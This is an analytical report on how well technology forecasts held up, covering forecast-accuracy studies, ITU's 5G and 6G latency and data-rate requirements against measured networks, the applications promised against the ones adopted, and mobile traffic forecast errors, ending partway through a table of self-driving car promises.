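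The evidence conflicts on whether forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they look. Fye and colleagues found that short-range forecasts did better. Mullins found no difference among long-range ones, with 34% correct at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The 30% rule may hide some of the effect, because it allows a 30-year forecast to miss by nine years. But under the same rule, Fye and colleagues found only 14% correct beyond ten years, so the choice of documents must matter a good deal.

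Forecasters who extended numerical trends did better than those who relied on expert opinion, by 48% to 16% in the 2018 study. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, so the study can't separate the weakness of expert opinion from the weakness of that report. Fye and colleagues had concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods at predicting when. The 2018 figures suggest that experts were worse at predicting whether something would happen, since only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in the statistical analysis came true at any date, against 52 of the 78 based on numerical trends.

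Computing has the best record. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, and no more than half in any other field. Kott and Perconti found 87% accuracy for information technologies, such as sensors and command systems, and 65% for physical ones, such as guns and vehicles. Albright attributes computing's record to long, steady trends in capability and cost that forecasters could extend. The chip roadmap's clock-speed figures show the risk of relying on such trends, since clock speed also rose steadily until heat stopped it.

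### How far to trust the grading

Some of the reassuring conclusions are weaker than they look. Mullins estimated that random guessing would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every method beat it. But she assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, then looked for evidence that it was worse. Expert opinion scored 17%, and the evidence was too weak to call it worse than guessing, but that doesn't show it was better. Muehlhauser also did not find the 21% baseline convincing.

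Fye and colleagues also reported that forecasts were as likely to be too cautious as too optimistic, as did Mullins. In the 2018 study, this comparison covers only the 236 of 423 forecasts whose events had happened. An event that never happens has no delay to measure, so the average leaves out the worst failures. Averaging the delay ratio over arrivals only has the same flaw.

The military study also has problems. When a forecaster had written that a technology was possible if certain research succeeded, Kott and Perconti removed the condition and graded the statement as an unconditional prediction. When the graders disagreed, the researchers chose the verdict themselves, giving more weight to the graders they considered most knowledgeable. The graders and researchers all worked for the Army, and the results support its long-range research. The paper also appeared in 2018, when missing technologies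 still had two years to arrive.

Muehlhauser hoped to learn how much to rely on long-range forecasts, but concluded that he could learn little of value from past ones. Forecasters had rarely stated their confidence, and there was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with. They also had little reason to be careful, because as far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies had ever gone back to check them.

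## The 5G latency requirement and the latency networks delivered

The best-known number in 5G is a latency of one millisecond (ms). ITU defined what the millisecond covered and how evaluators should check it, which came close to a rule for judging whether the forecast came true. The check covered much less than remote surgery and self-driving cars, which ITU's vision had linked to low latency.

### What ITU required

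In its 2015 vision, ITU expected 5G to provide "1 ms over-the-air latency", against 10 ms for 4G. It defined latency as the radio network's contribution to the time that a packet, a small block of data, takes to get from its source to its destination, so from the start the 1 ms figure excluded delays elsewhere along the route.

In its 2017 draft requirements, ITU split the figure in two, with 4 ms for enhanced mobile broadband, the service that ordinary phones use, and 1 ms for URLLC. Both are one-way times across the radio link, for a network with a single user, a phone that is already active, and a packet that contains little more than its address header. ITU allowed a phone that has gone idle to save its battery 20 ms to start sending, and encouraged developers to aim for 10 ms.

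URLLC also had a reliability requirement. The network had to deliver a 32-byte packet within 1 ms with a probability of 1 − 10⁻⁵, even to a device at the edge of a city cell, so at most one packet in 100,000 could be lost or late. A packet of that size carries about 20 bytes of useful data, enough for a sensor reading but not for a video frame.

Meeting the reliability condition is harder than meeting the latency figure, because radio links make errors and networks usually correct them by sending the packet again. A simple model of the average delay is

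average latency = T + p × R

where T is the time for the first attempt, p is the chance that it fails and R is the extra time for a repeat. Suppose that T and R are both 0.6 ms and that one attempt in ten fails. The average is 0.66 ms, comfortably under the limit. But one packet in ten takes at least 1.2 ms, and the reliability condition tolerates only one late packet in 100,000. The network would have to make the first attempt succeed 99.999% of the time, by adding so much redundancy to each packet that it uses far more spectrum.

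ITU's evaluation was largely paper-based. Developers and independent groups calculated latency by adding up the delays in the design, simulated reliability on computers, and checked requirements such as bandwidth by inspecting the specification.

### One packet's journey

Suppose that a phone sends a short message to a server and waits for the reply.

| Step | What happens | Does ITU's figure include it? |
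|---|---|---|
| Handset | An app creates the message and passes it to the phone's modem | Only the modem's part |
| Radio | The phone waits for its turn and transmits, and the base station decodes the packet | Yes |
| Transport | Fibre carries the packet to the operator's core network | No |
| Core network | A gateway identifies the customer and forwards the packet | No |
| Internet and server | The packet crosses other networks, and the server works out a reply | No |
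| Return | The reply travels back and crosses the radio link again | The radio link only, as a separate one-way time |

The wait at the radio step can use up the millisecond by itself. Most 5G in the middle frequency bands uses the same frequencies in both directions, so phones and base stations take turns. In a common pattern, three time slots carry data to phones, one is mixed and one carries data from phones. Each slot lasts 0.5 ms, so the pattern repeats every 2.5 ms, and a phone that has just missed its turn may wait about 2 ms. Often it must use one turn to ask for permission and then send its data in a later one.

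Processing also adds delay. According to calculations in *Is Classical Error Control Ready for IMT-2030?* (2026), a very short packet in this kind of network spends 0.071 ms on the air, while a standard handset needs 0.786 ms for processing, eleven times as long. One retransmission brings the total to 1.96 ms. With a faster class of handset, the total is 1.00 ms, which leaves no margin.

Beyond the base station, distance sets a limit that no radio can remove. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so the fibre's share of a round trip is

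round trip in ms = 2 × distance in km ÷ 200

A round trip of 1 ms limits the server's distance to 100 km, even with a straight cable, no radio link and a server that replies instantly. With a URLLC radio link that takes the full 1 ms each way, the round trip to the same server is 3 ms. An ordinary broadband customer whose server is 1,000 km away could wait 18 ms on a network that exactly meets ITU's requirement, with 4 ms of radio delay each way and 10 ms in the cable, so a speed test showing that delay would not mean the network had missed the requirement.

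### The latency that phones measured

Field measurements show that commercial networks can come close to these limits, but only in favourable places. *A Variegated Look at 5G in the Wild* (Narayanan et al., 2021) measured round trips between phones in the United States and speed-test servers at different distances. The shortest, over Verizon's millimetre-wave network to a server in the same city, took about 6 ms. That is less than the 8 ms that ITU's broadband requirement allows for the two radio legs alone, but about six times the widely quoted 1 ms.

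Fezeu and colleagues (2023) measured delay on the radio link in *An In-Depth Measurement Analysis of 5G mmWave PHY Latency and Its Impact on End-to-End Delay*. They recorded the control messages that phones and base stations exchange on commercial networks. The fastest transmissions took 0.09 ms to the phone and 0.76 ms from it, so commercial equipment could get below a millisecond, but it rarely did. Weak signals, retransmissions, scheduling and movement added delay, and the distance to the server added more.

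Millimetre-wave networks are the best case for latency because they use very high frequencies, where time slots are several times shorter than in the middle bands. But their signal reaches only a few hundred metres, and walls block most of it. Most 5G customers spend most of their time on lower frequencies, where ordinary speed tests typically measure round trips in the tens of milliseconds.

Both results also come from a period when American millimetre-wave service was non-standalone, so packets still passed through a 4G core network. A standalone network has a 5G core, which lets the operator put a gateway close to the customer, for instance inside a factory, and reserve capacity for particular traffic. It uses the same radio, so switching to standalone mainly shortens the part of the trip that ITU's figure leaves out. An operator that installs a 5G core but keeps its gateways in distant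 cities should expect little improvement.

Most operators have not switched to standalone 5G. In June 2026 the equipment maker Ericsson counted about 390 operators with 5G service, of which just over 90 had standalone networks. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *NGMN Addresses Multi-RAT Spectrum Sharing Ahead of 3GPP RAN#114 Meeting* (2026) attributes the delay partly to 3GPP, which divided manufacturers' effort by specifying several ways to combine 4G and 5G. It also argues that 3GPP described the 5G core only at a high level, so different suppliers' cores did not work together.

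ITU's requirement also assumes a single user, so it leaves out the time a packet on a busy network spends queuing behind other people's data. Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), in *6G*, cite research by the AI-RAN Alliance, an industry group, in which nearly half of the world's 5G users had connectivity problems at peak hours. The alliance has an interest in selling solutions, and the figure covers all kinds of problems, but it suggests that the usual network is far from empty.

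### Did the approved standard meet the URLLC requirement?

ITU accepted three technologies as 5G in 2020, and some engineers think it should not have. In the comments below the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *IMT-2030 (“6G”) Minimum Technology Performance Requirements for Radio Interface Technologies* (2026), one reader writes that none of the three met the URLLC requirements for latency or reliability, and hopes that ITU will enforce its 6G requirements better.

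According to another comment, 3GPP officially "froze" Release 16 of its specifications, which contained a package of URLLC improvements, in June 2020, but did not complete and approve the radio part of that package until 22 December 2022. ITU's first two editions of the 5G standard, from February 2021 and February 2022, therefore left that part out, and only later editions included it. On this account, ITU certified 5G as a whole while the standard still lacked the means of achieving practical URLLC.

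In ITU's defence, its process did test the requirement, and the independent groups raised no concerns. The first 5G release, Release 15, also had the main tools for low latency, including very short transmissions, faster handset processing and a way for devices to send without first requesting permission. Release 16 had a harder target, roughly 0.5 to 1 ms with only one failure in a million, so a delay in finishing it does not show that Release 15 missed the easier 2017 target.

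Some of the critics' details are also unreliable. The first comment gives the limit for waking an idle device as 10 ms, but ITU required 20 ms and only encouraged 10 ms. The second relies partly on the date when 3GPP closed a work item, which can stay open for testing and corrections after engineers have written the main text.

The retransmission figures help explain why both sides are so confident. A standard handset that needs one repeat misses the 1 ms limit by almost a millisecond, and a fast one barely meets it. A network can stay below the limit if the packet gets through on the first attempt, on a frequency band where the phone does not have to wait its turn. ITU asked whether the technology could meet the limit in some configuration, and 5G probably passed that test. The approval did not mean that operators would run their networks that way. Doing so reduces capacity, and operators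 earn most of their money from customers who would rather have faster downloads.

The 1 ms radio link was specified roughly on schedule, and Fezeu and colleagues showed that a commercial network could occasionally reach it. Ordinary phone subscriptions still do not include it.

### Twenty gigabits per second

The peak data rate had a similar history, and operators have described the gap themselves. ITU required 20 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) to a single device. 3GPP's *Moderator's summary on 6GR peak data rate* (2025), written for a debate about 6G, reproduces the calculation used to show that 5G met this requirement. The calculation assumes eight parallel data streams, a dense form of signal that packs eight bits into each symbol, and more than 400 megahertz (MHz) of spectrum. In some configurations the device needs over 1,000 MHz. According to a note under the results, 5G equipment does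 not necessarily support the bandwidths listed.

In the same debate, a group that included Orange, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and AT&T put the typical peak rate in most markets at about 2 Gbit/s, a tenth of the 20 Gbit/s requirement. Their networks used about 100 MHz and four streams. Using half the streams and a quarter of the spectrum cuts 20 Gbit/s to 2.5 Gbit/s, and splitting time between downloads and uploads accounts for much of the remaining difference. Even with 400 MHz, the operators expected only about 7.5 Gbit/s.

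These were peak rates, so most customers would get less. The operators also had a reason to stress the gap, because a higher 6G requirement could make them buy equipment whose full speed they could not use. But the arithmetic is easy to check, and nobody in the summary disputes the 2 Gbit/s figure.

Proposals for 6G's peak data rate ranged from keeping 5G's 20 Gbit/s to raising it to 100 Gbit/s. 6G-IA's *Minimum requirements related to technical performance for IMT-2030 radio interface(s)* (2025), a contribution from the European industry, suggested 20 to 50 Gbit/s. The Chinese manufacturer ZTE wanted 100 Gbit/s and warned that anything less than double the 5G figure could create a "negative impression". SK Telecom, one of the operators that South Korea's regulator fined for exaggerating 5G speeds, preferred to set no number, but if there had to be one, it wanted the label "Theoretical Peak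 Data Rate".

The moderator's compromise was 36 Gbit/s, which is 600 MHz of spectrum multiplied by an efficiency of 60 bits per second per hertz. According to Soldani and colleagues, who work for the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile, ITU's 6G draft contains the same 36 Gbit/s but requires a bandwidth of only 400 MHz or more. At the same efficiency, 400 MHz gives 24 Gbit/s. As with 5G, a technology can meet the bandwidth requirement and still need more spectrum to reach the peak rate.

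Soldani and colleagues use the term "specification trap" for the habit of using peak rates in place of results for customers. They propose that operators sell guarantees instead, with an agreed way to measure the service and a remedy when it falls short. They admit that nobody has yet shown that customers will pay extra for these guarantees.

### The 6G requirements

ARIB's *ITU-R WP 5D 第 51 回会合の概要報告* (2026), a summary by a Japanese radio standards body, reports that ITU's experts agreed on every target value in the 6G requirements at a meeting in Geneva in February 2026. ITU restricted the draft to its members until approval, so the 6G minimums below come from Soldani and colleagues. The vision values are the research targets that ITU published with its 6G framework.

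| Capability | 5G minimum, 2017 | 6G vision, 2023 | 6G minimum, 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way radio latency, broadband | 4 ms | No separate value | 4 ms |
| One-way radio latency, low-latency service | 1 ms | 0.1 to 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Failures allowed within the time limit | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Devices per square kilometre | 1 million | 1 million to 100 million | 1 million |
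| Download speed that 95% of users exceed in dense cities | 100 Mbit/s | Not compared here | 300 Mbit/s |
| Upload speed that 95% of users exceed in dense cities | 50 Mbit/s | Not compared here | 50 Mbit/s |
| Positioning accuracy | None | 1 to 10 cm | 0.75 m in factories, 6 m in cities |

The low-latency service is now called hyper-reliable and low-latency communication, but its minimum requirements are the same as those of URLLC. For latency, reliability and device density, the experts chose the easiest value in the vision's range. For positioning, they chose a figure more than seven times looser than the least demanding end of the range. ITU had said that the ranges were only research targets, but anyone who read the vision's 0.1 ms as a forecast of the 6G standard would already be wrong by a factor of ten.

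Engineers can still aim to do better than the minimum requirement. *Is Classical Error Control Ready for IMT-2030?* uses 0.5 ms as the 6G latency target, and Soldani and colleagues propose contracts that allow only one failure in a million. Keeping the 5G minimum for 6G may be sensible, since few networks meet even that.

Lee counts 20 requirements for 6G, of which 14 come from 5G and six are new. The 2017 draft listed 13 requirements, because it treated the radio delay and the time to wake an idle phone as one item. ITU says that seven of the 20 are new, so the two counts must classify one item differently. Lee's six new requirements are positioning, sensing, AI, resilience, extended connectivity (the distance that a link can reach, which India had proposed) and a "composite" requirement, which presumably tests several measures together. Sensing means using radio reflections to detect objects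 that carry no device, and a candidate must detect 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The 6G evaluation is again done largely on paper and uses seven standard test environments. For link distance, developers only have to supply information. The low-latency test has moved from a large city cell to a factory hall, where base stations can be much closer to the machines but metal equipment can block the signal.

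According to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, the rules that ITU's experts sent for approval in October 2026 say that a single technology must meet the requirements in at least six of the seven environments, including the factory hall. A set of complementary technologies must together cover all seven. Either kind of candidate must also meet the requirements for AI or those for ubiquitous connectivity, but need not meet both. A technology could therefore qualify as 6G without meeting the AI requirements, although AI is one of the six uses in ITU's framework.

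As of 5 December 2026, ITU does not appear to have announced whether the parent study group approved the requirements at its 1 December meeting. There is little room for a long delay, since submissions open in February 2027.

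## The applications promised for mobile networks and the ones people used

Customers had no use for a one-millisecond radio link without applications that needed it. In 2015, the uses ITU foresaw included remote surgery, self-driving cars, factory control, augmented reality (computer images laid over the user's view of the world), 3D video and very large networks of sensors. Ericsson's *Mobility Report* (June 2026) put 5G at a third of the world's mobile subscriptions by the end of 2025, above the 30% that some forecasters treat as wide use. 5G itself has therefore become common, but most of the promised uses are at an earlier stage.

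| Promised use | Stage in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Remote surgery | Demonstrated | Surgeons have operated over 5G since 2019, but it remains rare |
| Self-driving cars | Offered in some cities | The cars drive with their own sensors and computers |
| Factory control | Offered on private networks | Fast control loops still run mostly over cables |
| Augmented reality | Offered | Makers shipped about 10 million smart glasses of all kinds in 2025 |
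| 3D video | Offered, then mostly withdrawn | The last big television makers dropped 3D sets by 2017 |
| Massive sensor networks | Offered, far below the forecast scale | Mobile networks connected 4.5 billion machines by the end of 2025, mostly without 5G |

### Remote surgery, cars and factories

Remote surgery was the most striking item on the list, but it had little need for a one-millisecond delay. In September 2001 the surgeon Jacques Marescaux, in New York, removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a transatlantic fibre link with a delay of about 155 ms. In March 2019 a surgeon in Sanya, in southern China, placed electrodes in the brain of a patient in Beijing over 5G. Light in a fibre takes at least 25 ms to travel the roughly 2,500 km between the two cities and back. Cutting the radio delay from the 4 ms that ITU allows for ordinary broadband to 1 ms would have saved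 only a few milliseconds at each end. A one-millisecond round trip is possible only within 100 km, and a surgeon that close could usually drive to the hospital.

Remote surgery has requirements that are harder to meet than the radio link. A hospital needs a surgical robot, a team beside the patient who can take over if the connection fails, an agreement on who is liable, and a reason to prefer a distant surgeon to a local one.

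Driverless taxis do not depend on low latency either. Level 4 taxis were already carrying passengers on existing networks in 2023, when SK Telecom wrote that Level 4 driving "requires 6G communication".

Factories have the best case for URLLC because machines, unlike people, can react within a millisecond. Some manufacturers have installed private mobile networks, which serve a single site, and Ericsson reports new ones in Czech factories. These networks mostly connect vehicles, cameras and handheld devices. It is hard to say how many run time-critical control, because Ericsson combines "Broadband and Critical IoT" (internet of things, meaning connected machines and objects rather than phones) in one category of 2.6 billion connections. Most of that category is ordinary wide-area devices that need more speed than a simple sensor.

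### Supply and demand for one millisecond

Dean Bubley, a British telecom analyst, argued in 2020 that both the supply of service with 1 ms latency and the demand for it were doubtful. If only supply is missing, the promised uses are late and will follow once operators upgrade their networks, but upgrades will not bring them if demand is missing.

Advocates of URLLC reply that 2020 was too early to judge. Hardly any operator had a standalone network then, and private networks were new. Operators are only now able to offer the low-latency features, so customers have had little chance to buy them.

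Part of this reply is right. Equipment makers regard the standalone delay as a mistake, and *Ericsson sees six-fold jump in uplink demand* (Blackman, 2026) reports that Ericsson is urging operators not to repeat it with 6G. But the delay explains less each year. Only about a quarter of 5G operators have gone standalone, but they include some of the largest. According to *Ericsson Mobility Report* (Baburajan, 2026), a summary of the November edition, standalone networks carry 2.12 billion of the more than 3.4 billion 5G subscriptions in 2026, including more than 65% of those in India. Most 5G subscriptions are therefore already on the kind of network that low-latency uses were supposed to need.

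Many operators use slicing, which reserves part of a network's capacity for a particular customer or application. IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson's Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* (2026) reports that Ericsson counted 106 commercial offers based on slicing in November 2026, up from 65 a year earlier. Ericsson's examples include payment terminals, live broadcasting, press photography and a Spanish service for concerts and public celebrations. These customers are paying for a connection that still works when thousands of people nearby are using their phones. This is an improvement on ordinary service, but nearly all of these applications would work with a delay of 20 or 30 ms.

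The doubt about supply is slowly becoming outdated for private sites and for countries with standalone networks. The doubt about demand looks stronger than in 2020, except perhaps in factories. Machines that need the fastest control can often use a cable, which is more reliable than any radio, so URLLC appeals mainly to owners of machines that must both move and react quickly.

### Glasses, 3D video and sensors

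Augmented reality depended on a device that people would want to wear. Ericsson puts worldwide shipments of smart glasses at about 10 million in 2025, against roughly 7.5 billion smartphone subscriptions. Analysts expect glasses without a display, which play audio and run an AI assistant, to take the largest share. Glasses with a display still need to become cheaper and last all day on a battery. In its traffic forecasts to 2031, Ericsson assumes that augmented and virtual reality will begin to catch on only towards the end of that period. Sales are growing fast from this small base, so augmented reality may still succeed, but later than promised.

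3D video had failed with television viewers before the first 5G phone went on sale. Ordinary 2D video made up about 75% of mobile data traffic at the end of 2025.

The sensor forecasts were the furthest off. A Chinese estimate in ITU's *IMT traffic estimates for the years 2020 to 2030* (2015) put machine connections on mobile networks at 7 billion in 2020 and 97 billion in 2030. It came from fitting an S-shaped curve to four years of data, in which connections rose from 213 million to 422 million, and assuming that growth would be fastest around 2020. In its November 2019 forecast, Ericsson (2019) counted only 1.3 billion. Its forecast of 5 billion by 2025 was close to the 4.5 billion that arrived, and it now expects almost 8 billion by the end of 2031.

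Around 2010, Ericsson began to promote a vision of 50 billion connected devices by 2020. When its forecasters later arrived at a much lower figure, executives debated whether and when to publish it, and approved publication one day before the planned launch. A member of the team recounts this in a company post that still describes the 50 billion as "a vision" that might soon become a forecast (Ericsson, 2021). At the end of 2025, the world had 22.3 billion IoT connections of all kinds, most of them short-range links such as Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. Adding every mobile subscription brings the total to about 31 billion.

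Whether 5G delivered its sensor capability depends on which technologies count as 5G. 3GPP included NB-IoT and Cat-M, two low-power technologies designed as extensions of 4G, in its 5G submission to ITU. If they count, the capability arrived on time. Cheap modems built on 5G itself are taking longer. Fourteen operators have launched RedCap, a simplified version of 5G, but Ericsson expects an even cheaper version, needed "to make 5G fully relevant for low-cost IoT", to reach its full commercial potential only from 2028. Measured from the 2015 vision, which promised the capability by 2020, that would be 13 years instead of 5, a delay ratio of 2.6.

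### SK Telecom's explanation

SK Telecom, among the first operators in the world to sell 5G, reviewed the vision's list in 2023. It said that remote surgery, autonomous driving, 3D video, ultra-high-definition streaming, and augmented and virtual reality had not become mainstream. It attributed most of the shortfall to the size and shape of devices, immature technology, weak demand and regulation, rather than to the network's performance.

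The individual cases mostly support the operator's finding that its network was not at fault, though an operator has an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Device limits held back augmented reality, and immature technology and regulation held back self-driving cars. 3D video fell short mainly because few people wanted it.

SK Telecom also conceded problems with 5G itself. The 20 Gbit/s peak rate had become an "icon", and customers mistook long-term goals for what the service would offer at launch. SK Telecom called the move from 3G to 4G revolutionary because it brought a new radio method and much wider channels, and the move to 5G evolutionary because it kept 4G's basic method and improved on it. 5G's higher frequencies also required more base stations, while customers expected coverage to match 4G's soon. The company wrote that a "more objective view" of 5G's prospects could have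 kept expectations under control.

The company does not seem to have taken its own advice. Its leading candidates for 6G were the same five services that it said the industry had expected 5G to bring: autonomous driving, urban air taxis, extended reality (which covers augmented and virtual reality), holograms and digital twins (live computer models of physical objects). It did add that these services would need progress in other industries too, and that the industry still had to find a killer service. But it gave no reason to expect the four causes to weaken by 2030.

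### Home broadband over mobile networks

The largest new use of mobile networks since 2015 is ordinary home internet access. Fixed wireless access connects a router in the house to a nearby base station instead of a cable in the street. Ericsson counts 185 million such connections at the end of 2025, or about 740 million people at four to a household. These connections produced 28% of all mobile network traffic.

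A home uses far more data than a phone. Fixed wireless carried about 57 exabytes a month, an exabyte being a billion gigabytes, so

57 billion GB ÷ 185 million connections ≈ 310 GB per connection per month

The average smartphone used 22 GB. In the United States, the three largest operators have more than 17 million fixed wireless customers and have accounted for most of the growth in home broadband for 16 quarters in a row. In India, Jio and Airtel together have almost 17 million.

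These figures need some care because Ericsson sells the equipment. They also include connections over 4G, so this is only partly a 5G success. Even Ericsson's forecast of 350 million connections in 2031 would be 17% of fixed broadband worldwide, short of the 30% threshold. But no other new use generates nearly as much traffic.

In 2015, ITU hardly mentioned home broadband over mobile networks. Its vision for 5G omits home broadband from both the list of uses and the diagram. The closest it comes is a sentence saying 5G is expected to match the experience of fixed networks as far as possible. ITU's traffic report lists the replacement of fixed broadband briefly, after screens in lifts and trains, among about a dozen secondary reasons for traffic growth. ITU did write that other uses, "currently not foreseen", would emerge. This was correct, but it could hardly have been wrong, so it counts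 for little as a forecast.

Operators noticed the opportunity soon afterwards. Verizon began selling home broadband over a pre-standard version of 5G in October 2018, before anyone could buy a 5G phone. By November 2019 Ericsson was forecasting 160 million fixed wireless connections for 2025, only 14% below the actual number.

None of SK Telecom's four causes held back fixed wireless. The device is a box that plugs into the wall, so size and battery life do not matter. The technology was mature, households were already paying for broadband, and regulators had no new safety question to settle. Fixed wireless also uses 5G's strength in carrying large amounts of data cheaply, and makes little use of the one-millisecond radio link.

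### Video calls on 3G

Something similar had happened with 3G. European operators paid heavily for 3G spectrum around 2000, including £22.5 billion in the United Kingdom. Many expected video calling to be the service that would win over customers. NTT DoCoMo sold a videophone when it launched 3G in Japan in October 2001, and the operator 3 put video calls at the centre of its British launch in 2003. The network set aside a 64 kbit/s channel for each call, and both people needed a suitable handset.

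Video calling worked on 3G, but few customers used it. 3G became popular later as a way to reach the internet from a phone, especially after Apple and others began selling smartphones. Video calling then spread through internet services such as Skype and Apple's FaceTime. FaceTime, released in 2010, at first ran only over Wi-Fi.

People did eventually make video calls, as the industry had promised, but later than forecast and with different technology. Operators had hoped to charge for each call, but app companies provided the calls over a general data connection and made the profit instead. The uses that 5G missed, such as remote surgery and augmented reality, may still become common too, but over a network that was not designed for them, and someone other than a mobile operator may make the money.

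### Traffic forecasts, too low and then too high

Forecasters had to guess how much data each of the failed uses would generate, as they did for fixed wireless. Traffic forecasts are easier to score than lists of uses because they contain a number and a date.

In 2011 the UMTS Forum, an industry association for 3G, forecast 127 exabytes of mobile traffic for the whole of 2020. According to Ericsson's data, mobile networks carried roughly 50 exabytes a month that year, or about 600 in total, nearly five times the forecast.

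Four years later, ITU's contributors expected worldwide traffic to grow between 10 and 100 times from 2020 to 2030. To compare a growth factor with yearly figures, take the root:

yearly growth = F^(1/n) − 1

where F is the growth factor and n is the number of years. Over ten years, a factor of 10 means 26% a year and a factor of 100 means 58%.

Traffic reached 210 exabytes a month in early 2026, about four times the 2020 level, or growth of roughly 30% a year. That is a little above the slow end of ITU's range and far below the fast end, which would have required more than 600 exabytes by then. But much of the growth came early. IEEE Techblog puts annual growth at around 50% for 2020 and below 20% for early 2025, with a slight recovery since to 22%. Ericsson now expects about 15% a year from 2026 to 2032. At that rate, traffic in 2030 would be about 435 exabytes a month, or eight to nine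 times the 2020 level, so even the tenfold increase at the bottom of ITU's range would be slightly too high.

| Forecast | Made in | Forecast value | Outcome | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMTS Forum, traffic in 2020 | 2011 | 127 EB in the year | About 600 EB | 0.2 |
| Chinese estimate for ITU, traffic in 2020 | 2015 | 57 EB a month | About 50 EB | 1.1 |
| Same estimate, traffic in 2025 | 2015 | 543 EB a month | 146 EB | 3.7 |
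| Ericsson, data per smartphone in 2020 | June 2015 | 4.9 GB a month | Already 7.2 GB in 2019 | Under 0.7 |
| Ericsson, 5G subscriptions in 2021 | November 2015 | 150 million | About 550 million | 0.3 |
| Ericsson, data per smartphone in 2025 | November 2019 | 24 GB a month | 22 GB | 1.1 |
| Ericsson, traffic in 2025 | November 2019 | 160 EB a month | 146 EB | 1.1 |

The two figures for actual 2025 traffic exclude fixed wireless. Including it would raise the total to 203 exabytes, still little more than a third of the Chinese estimate.

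Ericsson has reviewed its own forecasts at least twice. For the tenth anniversary of its report, Ericsson (2021) compared its November 2015 forecast with the situation six years later. The forecast had put mobile subscriptions at 9.1 billion in 2021 (Ericsson, 2015), but there were still only about 8.3 billion in mid-2022. It had also underestimated 5G subscriptions by a factor of almost four. Earlier in 2015, the company had underestimated data use per smartphone as well (Ericsson, 2015).

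The November 2026 review of the 2019 forecast was more favorable to Ericsson. Traffic was 5% below forecast with fixed wireless and 9% below without it, while 5G subscriptions were 14% above. Ericsson had expected 5G to carry 45% of mobile data in 2025, and it carried 48%. These are good results for a forecast made six years ahead, although 5G was already on sale at the time. Ericsson also lowered its traffic forecasts several times in the meantime.

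Ericsson publishes both the forecasts and the traffic figures used to check them, and it sometimes revises those figures. Light Reading's *Ericsson lops exabytes off stats and shows why telcos don't spend* describes how the company cut its figures for past traffic in 2024 by tens of exabytes. Some revisions are larger than a 9% forecast error.

### Why the same method missed in both directions

Traffic is the number of subscriptions multiplied by the data each one uses, so errors in the two estimates multiply too. The Chinese estimate for 2025 was 13.8 billion subscriptions using 39.4 GB each, and the outcome was 8.8 billion using about 16.6 GB. The estimate was therefore 1.6 times the actual figure for subscriptions and 2.4 times the actual figure for data per subscription, which multiply to roughly the 3.7 in the table.

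The estimators had fitted a curve to traffic from 2005 to 2012, when it grew about a thousandfold. Customers were replacing basic phones with smartphones, which multiplied their data use. This kind of adoption follows an S-shape, slow at first, then steep, then flat once nearly everyone has switched. A forecast extended from the slow part will be too low, and one extended from the steep part will eventually be too high.

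The UMTS Forum made its forecast early in the growth of mobile traffic. ITU's figures put traffic at about 0.26 exabytes a month in 2010, so the Forum's forecast required growth of about 45% a year, while the actual rate to 2020 was about 70%. By 2015 traffic was rising steeply. In its 2021 review, Ericsson dated the mass-market growth of 4G to 2014 and 2015, when 4G networks covered about 40% of the world's people. The Chinese estimate was nearly right for 2020, but it projected growth of 54% a year through the 2020s.

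The analyst Keith Mallinson was luckier with his timing when he forecast a thousandfold rise in mobile broadband traffic in 2011. Mallinson (2026), *Fifteen years on, how did that 1,000x mobile broadband forecast fare?*, judges himself "sort-of right". This is his own assessment, but traffic in late 2026 was about 900 times the 2010 figure, which roughly supports it. A thousandfold rise over 15 years is 58% growth a year, the same rate as ITU's hundredfold rise in ten. That rate was nearly right for the period starting in 2010 but far too high for the one starting in 2020.

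South Korean data show why 5G did not start another period of steep traffic growth. In 2014 a Korean 4G smartphone customer used 3.34 GB a month and a 3G customer used 1 GB. ITU's contributors took this as a sign of how the next generation would affect traffic. By 2023, SK Telecom's 5G customers were using just over 50% more data than its 4G customers, even though a gigabyte cost more than 70% less on 5G. Heavy users tend to upgrade first, so both comparisons probably overstate the effect of the network. Even so, data use rose much less with 5G than with 4G, because people could already watch as much video as they liked on 4G.

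Another period of steep traffic growth would have needed a new device. Ericsson explains its 2019 miss by saying that data-hungry augmented and virtual reality services "did not reach the market or scale as expected". Part of the error in the traffic forecasts therefore came from wrong predictions about which applications people would use.

Commercial interest may have pushed some estimates upwards, since ITU uses traffic forecasts to work out how much spectrum mobile networks need, and equipment makers benefit from high estimates. But the UMTS Forum represented the same industry and its forecast was far too low, so commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation. Assumptions about how much growth would slow mattered more. In ITU's report, Ericsson contributed a scenario in which the growth of data per device fell from 30% a year to 15% by 2030. Data per smartphone grew by about 20% a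 year between 2019 and 2025, in line with that scenario. Nokia's contribution held the growth of data per subscription at 25% a year throughout and added 5% or 15% a year for growth in the number of subscriptions, which has been about 2% a year. On those assumptions, traffic would grow 26 to 70 times.

Forecasts were more accurate about the mix of traffic than about the amount. The Chinese estimate implied that video would be about 80% of traffic between people in 2025, and Ericsson reports 75%. ITU also expected download traffic to be seven to ten times upload traffic, or more, and it is now about nine times. Ericsson thinks AI could change this, because people send more to an AI application than to a video service. AI traffic on one network it studied was 70% download and 30% upload, but made up only 0.31% of the data. AI raises upload traffic to three times its 2025 level by 2031 in Ericsson's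 medium scenario, and to five times in its high scenario. Much of that growth again depends on glasses and other devices that few people own yet.

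## Self-driving cars: dates, conditions and reliability

Self-driving cars were on ITU's list of uses for 5G, but the promises people remember came from carmakers, technology firms and politicians. These speakers usually gave a year, though most said little about where the car would drive, in what weather, or whether someone would have to watch the road.

### Eight dated promises

| Who and when | The promise | Conditions given |
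|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people would soon ride in the cars: "You can count on one hand the number of years" | None |
| Nissan, August 2013 | "multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles by the year 2020" | Prices that ordinary buyers could pay |
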